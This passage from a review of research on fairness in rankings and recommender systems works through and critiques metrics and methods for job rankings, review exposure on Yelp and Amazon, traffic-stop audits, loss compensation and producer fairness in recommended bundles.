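However, the test can then no longer detect real bias against her either. Pooling the cities would help. Suppose each of the 56 cities had one Asian woman, and in 45 of them she was in the bottom half of the list. If the cities are independent, a result at least that bad would occur by chance less than once in 300,000 tries. That would be strong evidence about the site as a whole, but it would not identify the cities responsible, which Amer-Yahia's queries were meant to do.

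Maximising coverage would not help Asian women, because it favours large groups. They make up 2 per cent of the workers, so they can add at most two percentage points of coverage, while women as a whole can add about 25. A fairer goal would require the results to cover a minimum share of each protected group, not just of the data as a whole. Statistical tests also don't measure the size of a difference. With enough data, even a trivial gap is statistically significant, so the analyst still needs a measure like the EMD to judge how much a difference matters.

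HELIOS, the newest system in this line, has been used to study discrimination. *Hypothesis Exploration with LLM-driven Intelligent Orchestration System* (dos Santos, de Almeida and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model proposes subgroups and a separate statistical module tests them. The module discards those that fail a false-discovery threshold and ranks the rest by coverage, diversity, homogeneity and "impact", which is the group's average outcome divided by the average for everyone. The researchers ran HELIOS on 86,113 traffic stops in Rhode Island, in what they call a civil rights audit. Black drivers held for 16 to 30 minutes for an "other traffic violation" were 1.41 times as likely to be arrested as drivers overall.

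That comparison cannot isolate race, because long stops may end in arrest more often whoever is driving. The natural comparison is with white drivers held equally long for the same violation, which is close to what Amer-Yahia's "variants" do for job rankings. The researchers also report that outcomes varied significantly more among Black drivers held for 16 to 30 minutes without drug involvement, whose arrest rate was 1.11 times the overall rate, and read this as a sign of systemic variability. But for a yes-or-no outcome with rate p, the variance is p(1 − p). As long as fewer than half of stops end in arrest, higher variance just means more arrests. Another group that they describe as older drivers has the label "1987-8801", which looks like a range of birth years with a typing error at the top. If so, these are the younger drivers. All three findings passed the significance filter, which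 protects against chance but not against a poor comparison or a misread label. (Dos Santos and colleagues say the case study shows feasibility, not superiority over other methods.)

### Reviewers and their influence

*R-Fairness* (Balzotti, Firmani and colleagues, including Amer-Yahia, 2025) examines whether review sites give some groups of reviewers more influence than others. A Yelp search for Italian restaurants, for example, returns a ranked list of restaurants, each with a ranked list of reviews. Reviewers have the most influence when their reviews appear near the top for a highly ranked restaurant. The paper defines fairness both for a single item and for a whole query.

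They start from the average exposure of a group's reviews, using the logarithmic formula from the first section. In long lists this hardly varies. The Amazon products in their data have more than 3,000 reviews each on average, and at that length position 100 has an exposure of 0.15 and position 3,000 still has 0.09. They therefore introduce *ratio exposure*, the group's total exposure divided by the most it could have if its reviews filled the top places:

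ratio exposure = (sum of the group's exposures) / (sum of the exposures of positions 1 to n), where n is the number of reviews in the group

A group with reviews at positions 2 and 4 has a total exposure of 0.63 + 0.43 = 1.06. Its maximum possible exposure, with reviews at positions 1 and 2, is 1 + 0.63 = 1.63. Its ratio exposure is therefore 1.06/1.63, or 0.65.

*Ratio treatment* divides this by the average utility of the group's reviews, where utility can be the number of likes or "useful" votes. If the two reviews average five likes, their ratio treatment is 0.13. A higher value means more visibility per like. The measure is undefined for a group whose reviews have no likes.

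*Weighted rank equality* compares the order of the reviews with a ranking by utility. For every pair of reviews, one from each of two groups, it multiplies the difference in utility by the difference in exposure. The product is negative when the less useful review is ranked higher. Such pairs count against the group whose review is ranked too low and in favour of the other group, while correctly ordered pairs count as zero. Dividing the total by the sum of the products' absolute values keeps the result between −1 and 1.

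Suppose a ranking places a man's review with four likes first, a woman's with ten likes second, and another man's with two likes third. Comparing the woman's review with the first gives (10 − 4) × (0.63 − 1) = −2.21, and comparing it with the third, which is correctly ranked below it, gives (10 − 2) × (0.63 − 0.50) = 1.05. The women's weighted rank equality is −2.21/(2.21 + 1.05), or −0.68. Moving the woman's review to first place would make it zero. However, a zero doesn't guarantee that the ranking is fair, because likes can be as prejudiced as customers' ratings of workers.

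For *query-level fairness*, Balzotti and colleagues multiply the group's value at each item by that item's exposure, then average the results over the items where the group appears. If the restaurant in the ratio-exposure example is second in the search results, the value of 0.65 becomes 0.65 × 0.63, or 0.41. This assumes that people read a few reviews of one restaurant and move on to the next, so the top review of the second restaurant can count for more than the fourth review of the first. That seems more realistic than joining all the reviews into one long list.

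However, ratio exposure at the query level averages only over the items where a group appears. A group whose only review is the top one at the first restaurant therefore gets 1, the maximum, while a group with the top review at each of the first ten restaurants gets 0.45, although the second group must have at least as much influence. The measure describes how visible a group is where it appears, not how much readers see of it overall.

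### What the Yelp and Amazon data show

The Yelp data contain about 7 million reviews of 150,000 businesses in 11 metropolitan areas, written by 2 million people. The Amazon data contain about 800,000 reviews of 213 products. On Yelp, Balzotti and colleagues grouped reviewers by number of reviews, number of fans, years on the site and attitude. For attitude, reviewers who gave more than four stars on average were "supporters", those who gave less than two were "haters", and the rest were "normal". On Amazon, they used sentiment, which a language model inferred from the text, and gender, which software guessed from usernames. Gender is the only protected attribute among the six, and the software could not determine it for 47 per cent of the reviews.

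Average exposure was nearly the same for every group, but ratio exposure differed. Groups that wrote more reviews generally had higher ratio exposure. The researchers acknowledge that larger groups tend to score higher, but they point to exceptions. For example, normal reviewers had only about twice the ratio exposure of haters, although they outnumbered haters by about ten to one.

The effect of group size is large, as a list of ten reviews shows:

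| Reviews by the group | Lowest possible ratio exposure | Average in a random order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| 9 | 0.83 | 0.96 |

A group with nine of the ten reviews gets a value of at least 0.83, even if the one other reviewer is first, whereas a lone reviewer in last place gets 0.29. Shuffling the reviews favours nobody, but it still gives the larger group more than twice the value of the smaller one.

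Chance could also explain the exception. A Yelp business in the data has about 47 reviews on average, and normal reviewers wrote 54 per cent of all reviews and haters 6 per cent. If 50 reviews, 27 by normal reviewers and 3 by haters, are put in random order, the average ratio exposures are 0.81 and 0.36. That is a ratio of 2.2, close to the reported "about two", so the result is not evidence that Yelp favours normal reviewers. This also weakens the paper's call for policies that give less active groups more of a voice, insofar as that call rests on ratio exposure. Dividing each value by its average over many random orders would remove most of the problem. Plain average exposure doesn't have this problem, because a random order gives every group the same expected value. The researchers replaced it because its results were flat, but the flat results may partly mean that the groups were treated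 alike.

Weighted rank equality does not reward size in this way, and it differed clearly between the sites. On Amazon it was close to zero for every group because the reviews were nearly in order of utility. On Yelp it ranged from −1 to 1 for every group, so each group was ranked too high at some businesses and too low at others. Balzotti and colleagues conclude that Yelp does not rank reviews by utility. However, they cite Yelp's open dataset, which as published gives each review's stars, date and votes but not its position on the page. If they used the order of the file, their result does not describe the order that Yelp's visitors see.

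For the query level, they took 71 Italian restaurants in Santa Barbara and sorted them by distance from the centre, stars, number of reviews, ascending price, and descending price. They used the first fifteen reviews of each restaurant. The ratio treatment of groups changed with the sorting, and some pairs of groups swapped places. People who had written 21 to 100 reviews now did about as well as, or better than, those who had written one to five, despite accounting for fewer reviews.

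Re-sorting changes only each restaurant's weight, which ranges from 1 for first place to 0.16 for 71st, and leaves its reviews unchanged. Results will therefore change for any group that does better at some restaurants than at others. The samples are also small. Fifteen reviews at each of 71 restaurants make at most 1,065, and if the most prolific reviewers wrote 5.5 per cent of them, as they did in the full data, that is fewer than 60 reviews, or less than one per restaurant. Separating the effect of a site's policy from these effects would require comparing the five sortings with a few hundred random ones.

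## Reducing unfairness in rankings and recommendations

A platform that finds a gap between groups can change people's scores or keep the scores and reorder the list. *Quantifying and Addressing Ranking Disparity in Human-Powered Data Acquisition* (Amer-Yahia, Elbassuoni and colleagues, 2021) covers repair in systems that rank people to decide who will supply data. El Atie (2018) had already treated a closely related problem in a master's thesis that Elbassuoni supervised. El Atie notes that many AI systems learn from data that crowdworkers produce, so a platform that gives its tasks mostly to certain groups may also skew the data. The thesis defines discrimination as unbalanced targeting of workers by the function that assigns tasks. Its method searches for the partitioning where this is worst, much as in the job rankings, and then corrects the assignment, which helps both the workers and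 whoever later uses the data.

### Changing the scores or the order

The simplest way to close an EMD gap is to move the two score distributions closer together. In the six-worker example, one can pair men and women by their rank within each group and move both scores in each pair towards their average. Moving them all the way gives Karim and Nadia 0.80 each, Luc and Julie 0.65, and Omar and Sara 0.50, which reduces the EMD to zero. Moving them halfway reduces the EMD from 0.23 to 0.12 and changes the order to Karim, Nadia, Luc, Julie, Omar, Sara.

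To measure this loss, we can multiply each worker's original score by the exposure of their new place and add up the results. With ties broken at random, the total falls by 0.7 per cent after the halfway repair and by 2.9 per cent after the full one. If the women's approval rates reflect prejudice, the true loss is smaller, and the repair may even improve the list.

LinkedIn's 2019 method reorders candidates without changing their scores. It fills the list from the top, choosing the highest-scoring remaining candidate unless a group is about to fall below its target share, in which case it chooses that group's highest-scoring remaining candidate. With a target of half women, the six-worker list needs one woman in the top two and two in the top four, which produces the same order as the halfway repair. LinkedIn reported that in a live test nearly three times as many searches gave representative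 results, without harming its business measures.

Reordering also avoids a limit of scoring each item separately. Singh, Kash and Ohannessian (2026), in *Scoring Is Not Enough*, prove that such scoring cannot always reach the best trade-off between utility and fairness, even if the scoring function is given every item's true relevance and group. Fairness depends on what else is in the list, which a separate score cannot take into account.

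Suppose all workers are equally good, so only gender could separate their scores. Unless it allows ties, a fixed scoring function must then rank all the men first or all the women first. In a list of one woman and two men, the fairest order puts the woman second, with an exposure of 0.63 against the men's average of 0.75, but the function can't produce that order. The smallest gap it can achieve is 0.32, by ranking the men first. In a list of two women and one man, ranking the women first gives the smaller gap, so whichever order the platform fixes will be the worse one for some lists.

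Singh and colleagues prove that random scores can also fall short, but this result depends on how they measure unfairness. They calculate the gap within each list and then average over lists, because each search produces only one list. Singh and Joachims (a different Singh), whose exposure constraints appeared in the first section, average exposure across lists before calculating the gap, so by their standard a random order of equally good workers is perfectly fair.

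Singh and colleagues propose estimating relevance first and then reordering with beam search, which builds a list one place at a time while keeping several promising partial lists. This method came much closer to the best trade-offs than scoring did, and it beat purely greedy reordering. A platform that repairs its scoring function once and uses it in every city could run into the limit they describe, because the mix of workers differs between cities.

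### Choosing among jobs and platforms

El Rabaa and colleagues, whose artificial platforms appeared in the section on measurement, help people choose among jobs and platforms without changing any ranking. They illustrate this with two imaginary users. Mary, a website developer, is looking for summer work and wants to know where people like her do best. Angela has jobs to post on several platforms and wants to treat workers fairly without exceeding her budget.

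Every combination of job, platform and group has a fairness value between 0 and 1. Mary belongs to several groups, so the framework uses the lowest value among them. A job that is fair to women and to white people but unfair to white women therefore gets a low value for a white woman. For Angela, the framework uses the lowest value among all the groups present.

| User and constraint | Goal | Difficulty | Method |
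|---|---|---|---|
| Mary, no constraint | The k fairest job-platform pairs | Easy | Adapted top-k algorithm |
| Mary, minimum total pay | The k fairest pairs that together pay enough | At least as hard as the knapsack problem | Dynamic programming |
| Angela, one overall budget | Highest total fairness, with each job on at most one platform | At least as hard as the knapsack problem | Dynamic programming |
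| Angela, a budget per platform | The same | Equivalent to the generalised assignment problem | Exact solvers or heuristics |

The knapsack problem is to pick the most valuable set of items that stays under a weight limit, and no known method is fast in every case. Dynamic programming goes through the job-platform pairs one at a time and compares taking each with leaving it. It stores the best result for each combination of places left to fill and pay still needed, so it never solves the same subproblem twice. The version with a budget per platform is harder still, and this method is unlikely to work for it.

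A small example shows how much the budget rule matters to Angela:

| Job | Platform X | Platform Y |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | fairness 0.9, cost 60 | fairness 0.7, cost 40 |
| Moving | fairness 0.8, cost 60 | fairness 0.5, cost 40 |

With 100 to spend in total, her best choice is to post the cleaning job on Y and the moving job on X, for a total fairness of 1.5. If she started with the fairest single option, cleaning on X, the total would be 1.4. If she instead has 50 for each platform, she can't afford X and can place only one job on Y, so the total falls to 0.7.

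El Rabaa and colleagues saw the same pattern with 20 jobs on TaskRabbit and the artificial platforms, using random costs. Total fairness rose with the overall budget until the budget reached 1,204, the cost of the fairest possible placement, and then stayed flat. When they divided a budget of 1,000 evenly among more and more platforms, fairness first rose because Angela had more choice, then fell because each platform's budget became too tight. For the hardest problem, three heuristics came within 2 per cent of the best answer on average and ran much faster than a general-purpose solver. In tests of Mary's problem with a pay constraint, five jobs that together met the minimum pay still had an average fairness of about 0.8.

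Oddly, Angela's total increases when she posts more jobs, so two jobs with a fairness of 0.5 each give a higher total than one job with 0.9. The lowest value also covers only groups that have workers for that job on that platform, so a platform with no Black women among its movers isn't penalized, although a Black woman looking for moving work might take their absence as a warning.

Mary has a different problem if the fairness values come from the EMD, which is the same whichever group ranks higher. A site that ranks her group far above the others then counts as unfair to her. El Rabaa and colleagues want to show Mary where she is most likely to get work, but their tool could steer her away from that site.

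### From a fairer list to fairer hiring

These repairs help workers only if a better place in the list leads to more work. Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju point out in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* that earlier researchers had evaluated fair rankings with click models from web search. In a large 2021 user study that simulated hiring decisions with TaskRabbit data, they tested whether fair ranking helps underrepresented candidates on hiring platforms, and whether the effect depends on the job, the candidate pool and which group is underrepresented. Fair ranking generally raised these candidates' selection rates, but the size of the effect depended heavily on the job and the candidates' profiles.

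The six-worker list shows how customers can undo part of a repair. If customers choose in proportion to exposure but are half as likely to pick a woman as a man in the same place, women get 23 per cent of the work with the original order and 27 per cent with LinkedIn's. Even with equal exposure, they would get only a third.

The objection applies most directly to the 2021 repair and any other method that changes scores or order. It also applies to Mary's tool, because her fairness values measure how platforms rank people, not whom customers hire. A platform with a fair ranking but prejudiced customers would therefore look like a good choice in the tool.

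### Users who compete for scarce items

Some of Amer-Yahia's later work concerns fairness to the people who receive recommendations. For example, there may be too few copies of a popular author's new book for everyone who wants one, and a system that always serves users in the same order will disappoint the same people each time. *SoCRATe* (Azzalini, Azzalini and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that keeps track of these disappointments and makes up for them in later rounds.

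A user's loss is the difference between the list they receive and the list they would have received if they were the only user. The system calculates this loss for each quality that matters to the user, such as price or relevance, weights the results by the user's preferences, and adds them up over the rounds. Users with the highest total go first in the next round.

*Loss Compensation in Multi-Session Recommendation Under Limited Item Availability* (Azzalini, Azzalini and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three users who prefer the same items in the same order. Each of six items has one or two copies, and each user gets three items. The first user gets the ideal list and has a loss of 0, the second has a loss of 0.3 and the third 0.9. The next round therefore reverses the order. But the first round uses up nine of the ten copies, so if nobody returns anything, going first next time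 helps very little. Compensation works only if new stock arrives or users leave some items for others.

The system can use a preference-driven strategy, which gives each user a full list before moving to the next, or round-robin, which gives everyone one item at a time. Suppose two users both rank four items in the order A, B, C, D, there is one copy of each item, and each user gets two. The preference-driven strategy gives one user A and B and the other C and D, while round-robin gives one A and C and the other B and D. Azzalini and colleagues recommend the preference-driven strategy when particular users seem likely to leave, and round-robin when the aim is for people to use as many items as possible.

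In the 2022 demonstration, on Amazon film and television data, the average total loss was 0.76 with preference-driven compensation and 0.89 without any. The standard deviation, which measures how unevenly the loss fell, was 0.42 with compensation and 0.94 without. But the baseline kept users in the same order every round, which is very unequal, and shuffling the order each round would also spread the loss. The 2024 paper includes shuffling as a comparison and reports that sorting by total loss always reduced the standard deviation. On synthetic data, the results were comparable to those from searching every possible order, which is feasible only for a few users because even ten can be ordered in 3.6 million ways.

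The formal goal is to minimise the standard deviation, which a system could do by serving everyone equally badly, so it is essential to check the average loss too. SoCRATe also treats users as individuals and does not consider protected attributes, so a small standard deviation doesn't rule out a gap between, say, men and women.

*Optimizing Neighborhoods for Fair Top-N Recommendation* (Eleftherakis, Koutrika and Amer-Yahia, 2024) also deals with fairness between groups. Many recommenders predict what a person will like from a "neighbourhood" of similar users or items. Suppose 60 per cent of the men in a woman's neighbourhood clicked on a job advertisement and 10 per cent of the women did. If women carry 80 per cent of the weight, the advertisement scores 0.20. If both genders carry equal weight, it scores 0.35 and may appear in her recommendations. But when the difference in clicks reflects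 what people want, balancing the neighbourhood makes her recommendations worse.

*Fair Neighbors*, DARELab's web page about the project, describes an earlier method, BNSLIM, that balances neighbourhoods in this way. BNSLIM is slow, and its rigid balancing often reduces accuracy. The researchers offer two new algorithms. One speeds up BNSLIM by splitting a large optimisation problem into easier parts and solving them in turn.

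### Producers whose items appear in bundles

In *Producer-Fairness in Sequential Bundle Recommendation*, Rio, Soare and Amer-Yahia (2025) study fairness to the people who make or sell the items. A site shows each user a bundle, a set of items that should suit the user and go well together, such as six films or a phone with a case and a charger. Users arrive one at a time, so the site has to choose each bundle without knowing who comes next.

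The quality of a bundle combines the average relevance of its items to the user with the average compatibility of its pairs:

quality = (1 − γ) × average relevance + γ × average compatibility

Most of the experiments use γ = 1/3. Every bundle has the same number of items and may contain only a limited number of each type, for example one charger.

The site divides producers into groups and sets a target share ρₖ for each group k, with the targets adding up to 1. Rio and colleagues define the group's exposure Eₖ as its share of all the items that the site recommends during a session. Every place in a bundle counts the same, unlike in the rankings discussed earlier. Fairness is perfect when Eₖ = ρₖ for every group. In practice they allow a tolerance ε and require:

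Eₖ ≥ ρₖ(1 − ε) for every group k

A minimum is enough, because the shares add up to 1. If every group reaches its full target, none can exceed it.

This condition covers a whole session, but the site can enforce it along the way by checking the running total after each user. Suppose each bundle contains six films, popular and less popular films each have a target of one half, and the tolerance is 10 per cent. Less popular films must then make up at least 45 per cent of all the films recommended so far. The first bundle must include three of them, since 45 per cent of six is 2.7, and the second and third bundles must also include three each. After the fourth bundle, the total must be at least 10.8. The site has already recommended nine less popular films, so it needs only two more, and this surplus from earlier bundles gives it more freedom to pursue quality.

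Integer linear programming finds the best bundle that meets all the conditions. It uses a yes-or-no variable for every candidate item and every pair of items, so 50 candidates need 1,225 pair variables and 200 need 19,900. The running time grows quickly:

| Candidate items | MovieLens (films) | Yelp (restaurants) | Amazon (phone accessories) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.7 s per user | 1.0 s | 0.1 s |
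| 100 | 3.4 s | 12.9 s | 0.5 s |
| 200 | 88.6 s | 184.0 s | 2.7 s |

Rio and colleagues therefore wrote faster heuristics, which run in less than a hundredth of a second. F3R prioritizes fairness. For each place in the bundle, it draws a group at random, using the target shares as probabilities, then picks the item from that group that most improves the bundle. FairWG starts with the most relevant item and fills the other places by quality plus a bonus, λ × (ρₖ − Eₖ), for items from groups that have had less than their target so far. The right weight λ is hard to guess, so AdaFairWG adjusts it after each user, doubling it when fairness is below the required level and halving it when fairness is comfortably above.

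They measure fairness by the group that falls furthest short of its target. If two groups each have a target of 50 per cent and get 60 and 40 per cent, the second is a fifth short and fairness is 0.8. With the same number of candidates, the exact method generally gave the best trade-off. But when the FairWG heuristic had 500 candidates and the exact method had 50, FairWG was still about a hundred times faster and could do better at high levels of fairness. In sessions of 500 users, AdaFairWG settled just above the required level.

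The exact method sometimes found no solution. On Amazon, with a target of a quarter each for Chinese, Japanese, South Korean and American brands, it failed even at a tolerance of 20 per cent. It succeeded, with an average bundle quality of 0.72, when the site started with a looser tolerance and tightened it during the session.

In one MovieLens user's bundle, the fairness condition replaced *Hamlet* and *Good Will Hunting* with *A Time to Kill* and *Some Folks Call It a Sling Blade*. Average relevance fell from 0.90 to 0.88 and compatibility from 0.92 to 0.84. With γ = 1/3, quality fell by about 4 per cent. Two-thirds of that loss came from the films fitting together less well, which a method based only on relevance would have missed.

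The example may also contain a labelling error. The researchers count a film as less popular if it has fewer than 20,000 votes on IMDb, and they list *A Time to Kill* with about 1,000. That would be surprisingly few for the 1996 Hollywood hit, so the software probably matched it to another film with the same title. If so, half of the improvement in this bundle went to a popular film.

The measured loss to users could be too high for another reason. Rio and colleagues predict relevance from past ratings and show that these predictions are generally higher for popular films. If part of that difference is bias, users lose less than measured when a popular film is replaced. Nobody in the experiments received a bundle, so it is unclear whether users would have noticed.

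The definition also leaves the hardest choice, setting the targets, to the site. Rio and colleagues mention legal requirements and support for less popular producers as possible grounds, but also paid promotion, so a site could meet the definition by selling exposure to the highest bidder. Equal targets for groups can still give the producers in them unequal exposure. American brands have 793 of the 1,290 Amazon items and South Korean brands have 142, so if each group got a quarter of the exposure, the average South Korean item would appear more than five times as often as the average American one.

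Some users may also lose more quality than others. If the tolerance tightens steadily from 20 to 10 per cent and the target is one half, less popular films must make up about 40 per cent of the first bundles and about 50 per cent of the last, so people who arrive late give up more quality. Rio and colleagues leave the effect on individual users to future work. Keeping a running record of each user's losses, as SoCRATe does, would be one way to share those losses among returning users.
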